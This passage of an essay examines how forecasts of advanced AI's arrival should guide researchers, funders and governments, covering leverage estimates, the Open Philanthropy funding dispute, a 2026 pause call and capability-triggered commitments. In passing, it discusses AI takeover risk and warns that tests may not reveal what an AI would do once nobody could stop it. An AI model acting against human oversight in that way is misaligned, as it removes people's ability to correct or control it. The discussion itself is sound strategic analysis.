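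The field's growth makes the first point plausible. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and people, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, the movement would be two to six times as large after eight years, so one person would make up a much smaller share of it than today.

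But growth also favours long timelines, because today's money and researchers can multiply before the critical period. Forethought adds a consideration that people often leave out. Preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, which could still go badly if, for example, a few people seized power. So the benefit is:

Value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

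Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated the second term for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. A value of 1 would mean that, if there is no takeover, a future close to the best possible one is certain.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both thought 2035 was the most promising date. A small group would find it easier to take control in 2027, and authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over AI by 2045. On these figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

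Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test, so they should concentrate on short timelines. Funders probably don't pass it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on dates such as 2045.

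These figures leave out how likely each scenario is. If a researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the achievable reduction in risk has to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times as large in 2027. MacAskill's estimates are also several times lower than Taylor's, but their ratios are similar, and only the ratios matter here. Forethought concedes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. The distinction between researchers and funders seems more reliable than the numbers, because it depends mainly on how quickly each can use their resources.

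Extra weight for short timelines belongs in the payoffs, not the probability. In the example of the two projects, the quick project's payoff of 10 already reflects how valuable early work is if AI comes soon. A researcher who thought short timelines were 40% likely but raised that to 60% because "short timelines matter more" would count that value twice and choose the wrong project.

### Whether the community already knows enough

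Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the AI safety community spends too much time on timelines. They argue that for years the risk has been high and near enough to justify action. They think a good plan should work whether AI arrives in three years or ten, so it shouldn't change with every new forecast. They also complain that people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and usually worse.

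It is often a mistake to abandon a project because it would end after the median forecast for AI's arrival. A five-year project may produce half its benefit in the first three years, and the later benefits still count if AI arrives late.

The rest of the argument holds for people whose forecasts are far from their thresholds. A campaigner who would demand a pause at any probability above 10% doesn't need to know whether the probability is 40% or 70%. But the difference is useful to a researcher choosing between a quick project and a slow one, and to a funder dividing a budget. Forecasts can also persuade people who haven't yet decided that AI deserves their attention, including most officials. A well-documented forecast may therefore be valuable to officials even when it doesn't change the forecaster's own decisions.

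### Open Philanthropy and the long timelines

The best-known dispute about whether a wrong timeline led to wrong decisions concerns Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the early work on AI safety. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argues that the roughly 30-year median in Cotra's Biological Anchors report and a low estimate of the danger determined where the money went. He recalls staff telling him that the chances of a grant for his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would depend on roughly those beliefs.

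Open Philanthropy acted on the possibility of earlier dates. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI risk until 2022, wrote that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036. He said that without this belief he would not have given AI risk such high priority. In 2021 he still put the chance at 10% or more by 2036, and at 50% by 2060. He now puts it at more than 50% by about 2031.

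Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action. He said he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy or sell a share without a full forecast of its price. He also thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted to spend more on technical research and less on policy.

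Other commenters mostly supported him. One believed that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years because staff thought they could achieve more in those scenarios. A researcher at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy remembered asking the funder's staff for their view on a question. They refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to adopt their opinions.

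Yudkowsky still argued that a funder who expects AI to be distant and probably safe will attract researchers who write the papers it wants, even if it says it is preparing for other possibilities. According to another commenter, the grant report for MIRI said that Open Philanthropy could have given anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. If so, concern about reputation affected at least one grant, but that is not evidence that beliefs about timelines did.

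Both sides may be partly right. The late median didn't stop Open Philanthropy from making AI a priority. But a funder also has to decide how much to spend and on what, and every error in the forecast makes those decisions worse. A funder who had expected AI around 2030 would probably have spent more, and sooner. Nobody in the discussion produced a list of grants and rejected applications that would show how large the effect was, so both sides rely mostly on the memories of people who were involved.

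### Whether early warnings cost credibility

People who warn that AI may become dangerous by a certain date risk losing their audience if that date passes uneventfully. Yudkowsky objected to the title of AI 2027 for this reason, saying he thought it would sacrifice credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo answered that the group would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand. Kokotajlo's first choice in an internal vote had been "What 2027 Looks Like", and he now thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Another commenter expected nobody to mind the title as long as AI clearly no longer looked like a normal technology by the end of 2027.

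Scott Alexander defends early warnings in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) broadcast. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor keeps objecting, and each harmless dose makes the doctor look more foolish. If some dose is dangerous, a doctor who waits to be sure will warn too late, so a careful doctor will have given several "wrong" warnings before the patient reaches that dose.

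When a disaster doesn't happen, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose someone warns every year that there is a 10% chance of a disaster, and five years pass without one. That would happen 59% of the time even if the warnings were exactly right. A listener who began with even odds between "10% a year" and "no danger" should now give the warnings about a 37% chance of being right, which is a moderate loss of trust. If the forecaster had said 90% a year, and that were right, five years without a disaster would be almost impossible, so the listener should stop trusting the warnings.

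Audiences rarely do this arithmetic. Many people hear "a 10% chance by 2027" as "it will happen in 2027", or ignore it. Forecasters can limit the damage to their credibility by repeating the probability whenever the date comes up, and by saying in advance what it would and wouldn't show if the year passed without the event. Some damage will remain, and campaigners should weigh it when deciding whether to give the warning. It matters more if they will need the same officials to listen again in 2030.

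### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a probability must therefore be able to justify it, and they think there are only three ways to do so:

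- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier accidents, but nothing resembling human extinction by AI has happened before.
- **A reliable model.** Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- **The forecaster's judgement.** Estimates based on judgement vary enormously. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

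They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because overestimating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

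Those figures depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. The exaggeration would show up much sooner on questions about rare events alone. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events occurred. But nobody has 300 resolved questions about catastrophes that resemble an AI takeover, so the objection still holds in practice.

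Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to existential risk and public policy, and do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using such forecasts. They also accept that someone who has predicted well-defined AI milestones accurately is likely to do so again. Their argument therefore gives a student little reason to ignore timelines when choosing a career, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to justify a law by a 10% chance of extinction.

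Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) is the usual reply to arguments of this kind, although he wrote it more than a year earlier, in response to Tyler Cowen of the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, so society should go ahead. Alexander compares this to astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but nobody would conclude that it was safe. Past cases don't help, he argues, because people can choose the ones that suit them. For example, no invention has ever wiped out humanity, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones.

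Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does, and they say they largely agree with him about giving probabilities to unique events. They base their case on the burden of proof, which they put on anyone who wants to restrict other people. A commenter on their essay found a weaker point in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since that is itself an uncertain forecast about the same subject.

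Alexander's rule of saying 50% when totally uncertain doesn't produce a timeline either. Someone who applied it to both "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2060" would have to conclude that AGI has no chance of arriving between those dates.

Unreliable probabilities can still be good enough for deciding on cheap policies. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of extinction. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.19% of the value one puts on avoiding extinction. At the experts' 3%, the limit is 1.5%. A policy that costs 0.1% is worthwhile on both estimates, so officials don't need to decide whom to believe, but one that costs 1% is worthwhile only on the experts' estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which is a stricter test. They also warn against treating extinction as infinitely bad, because any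 probability above zero would then justify any cost, so the size of the forecast probability would no longer matter.

### The call for a pause

The pause that Lifland and colleagues called for in November 2026 would ideally cover the whole industry and be followed by an international agreement. Besides their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, their argument needs these premises:

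1. Companies are not on track to make such an AI share human goals.
2. Using one that doesn't to build its own successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position.
3. If an American company trains it soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

The date mainly affects what should happen first. If SAR were ten years away, governments could negotiate first and slow down later, but if it may be only a year away, a treaty would probably come too late unless companies stopped first. The demand therefore depends on a forecast that changed greatly in less than three months. Even so, the August forecasts would already have justified starting negotiations, because Kokotajlo then gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029 and international agreements often take years.

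Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. It adds that many others remain sceptical. Christiano was also responding to METR's report on Anthropic, so his timeline is not independent evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause mainly for reasons other than when advanced AI will arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's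 lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause at once, partly to show China that America is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Amodei and Lifland would still disagree about most of this even with a perfect forecast of SAR, because they also differ about whether China would accept a deal and how hard it is to make AI safe. For a reader deciding which of them to support, those questions deserve at least as much attention as when SAR will arrive.

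### Ways to rely less on dates

#### Actions that are good under many timelines

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in things that would help whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples include technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate.

An option that does fairly well in every scenario may not be the best in any of them. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example could also choose a project worth 8 whenever AI arrives. It would beat both the quick and the slow project for probabilities between about 36% and 67%. But someone whose probability is 90% would give up 1.4 units of expected value in exchange for not having to trust the forecast.

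Plans described as good under many timelines are rarely good under the shortest ones. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time if the leaders of some AI companies are right about the next few years. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and give priority to whatever they can do quickly, which is a partial bet on short timelines.

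#### Commitments triggered by capabilities

A company or government can also promise to act when AI reaches a measured level, whenever that happens. For instance, a company might promise to strengthen its security before using any model that can do most of its research. People can agree on this plan even if they disagree about when it will be needed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink any assumption of long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

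However, they are wary of making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically. The right level of capability is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute its importance when AI reaches it.

The measurement can also come too late. From May to November 2026, METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A promise to act when AI reached a 24-hour time horizon could have gone unfulfilled for those six months because nobody could confirm that it had. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they would have roughly tripled in that time.

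To work, a trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If AI's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the trigger must be this far below the dangerous level:

Doublings of warning needed = months to measure, decide and act ÷ doubling time in months

A company that starts preparing when AI reaches a trigger level doesn't need to predict a date, but it still needs to predict a growth rate. Suppose it needs two months to measure a capability, four to decide what to do, and six to improve its security. If time horizons double every seven months, a trigger at about 30% of the dangerous level is early enough. If they double every 3.6 months, the company needs 3.3 doublings of warning, so the trigger should be at about a tenth of that level. A company that chose 30% because it expected slow progress would then be only halfway through its preparations when AI reached the dangerous level.

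There may be no safe way to measure some dangers. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he warns that the answers may come only when it is too late to use them. A test can show how long a task AI can complete, but it may not show what an AI would do once nobody could stop it. Similarly, Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but his statement doesn't specify a test result that would change his mind, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met.

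Some policies can wait for visible effects. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments expand help for workers in response to job losses, but point out that the programmes take years to set up. A government has to build them before the losses appear, so it still needs a rough forecast of how soon the losses might start.

#### Scheduled reviews

A person or organisation can also act on today's forecast and set a date to reconsider. This works well for choices that are easy to reverse, such as a one-year grant, but badly for ones like founding a university department, where the costs come before that date.

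Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators continuously. An organisation that reviewed its plans each August would have kept its old assumptions for nine months after the November forecasts.

If reviews are very frequent, however, people may keep changing projects and finish none of them. A sensible limit is to switch only when the new project is better by more than the work that switching would waste. In the example of the two projects, suppose that abandoning the quick project would waste one unit of work. The slow project is better by more than one unit only when the probability of advanced AI within five years is below 7/17, or about 41%. A researcher who started the quick project when the forecast was 60% can therefore ignore any new forecast that stays above 41%.
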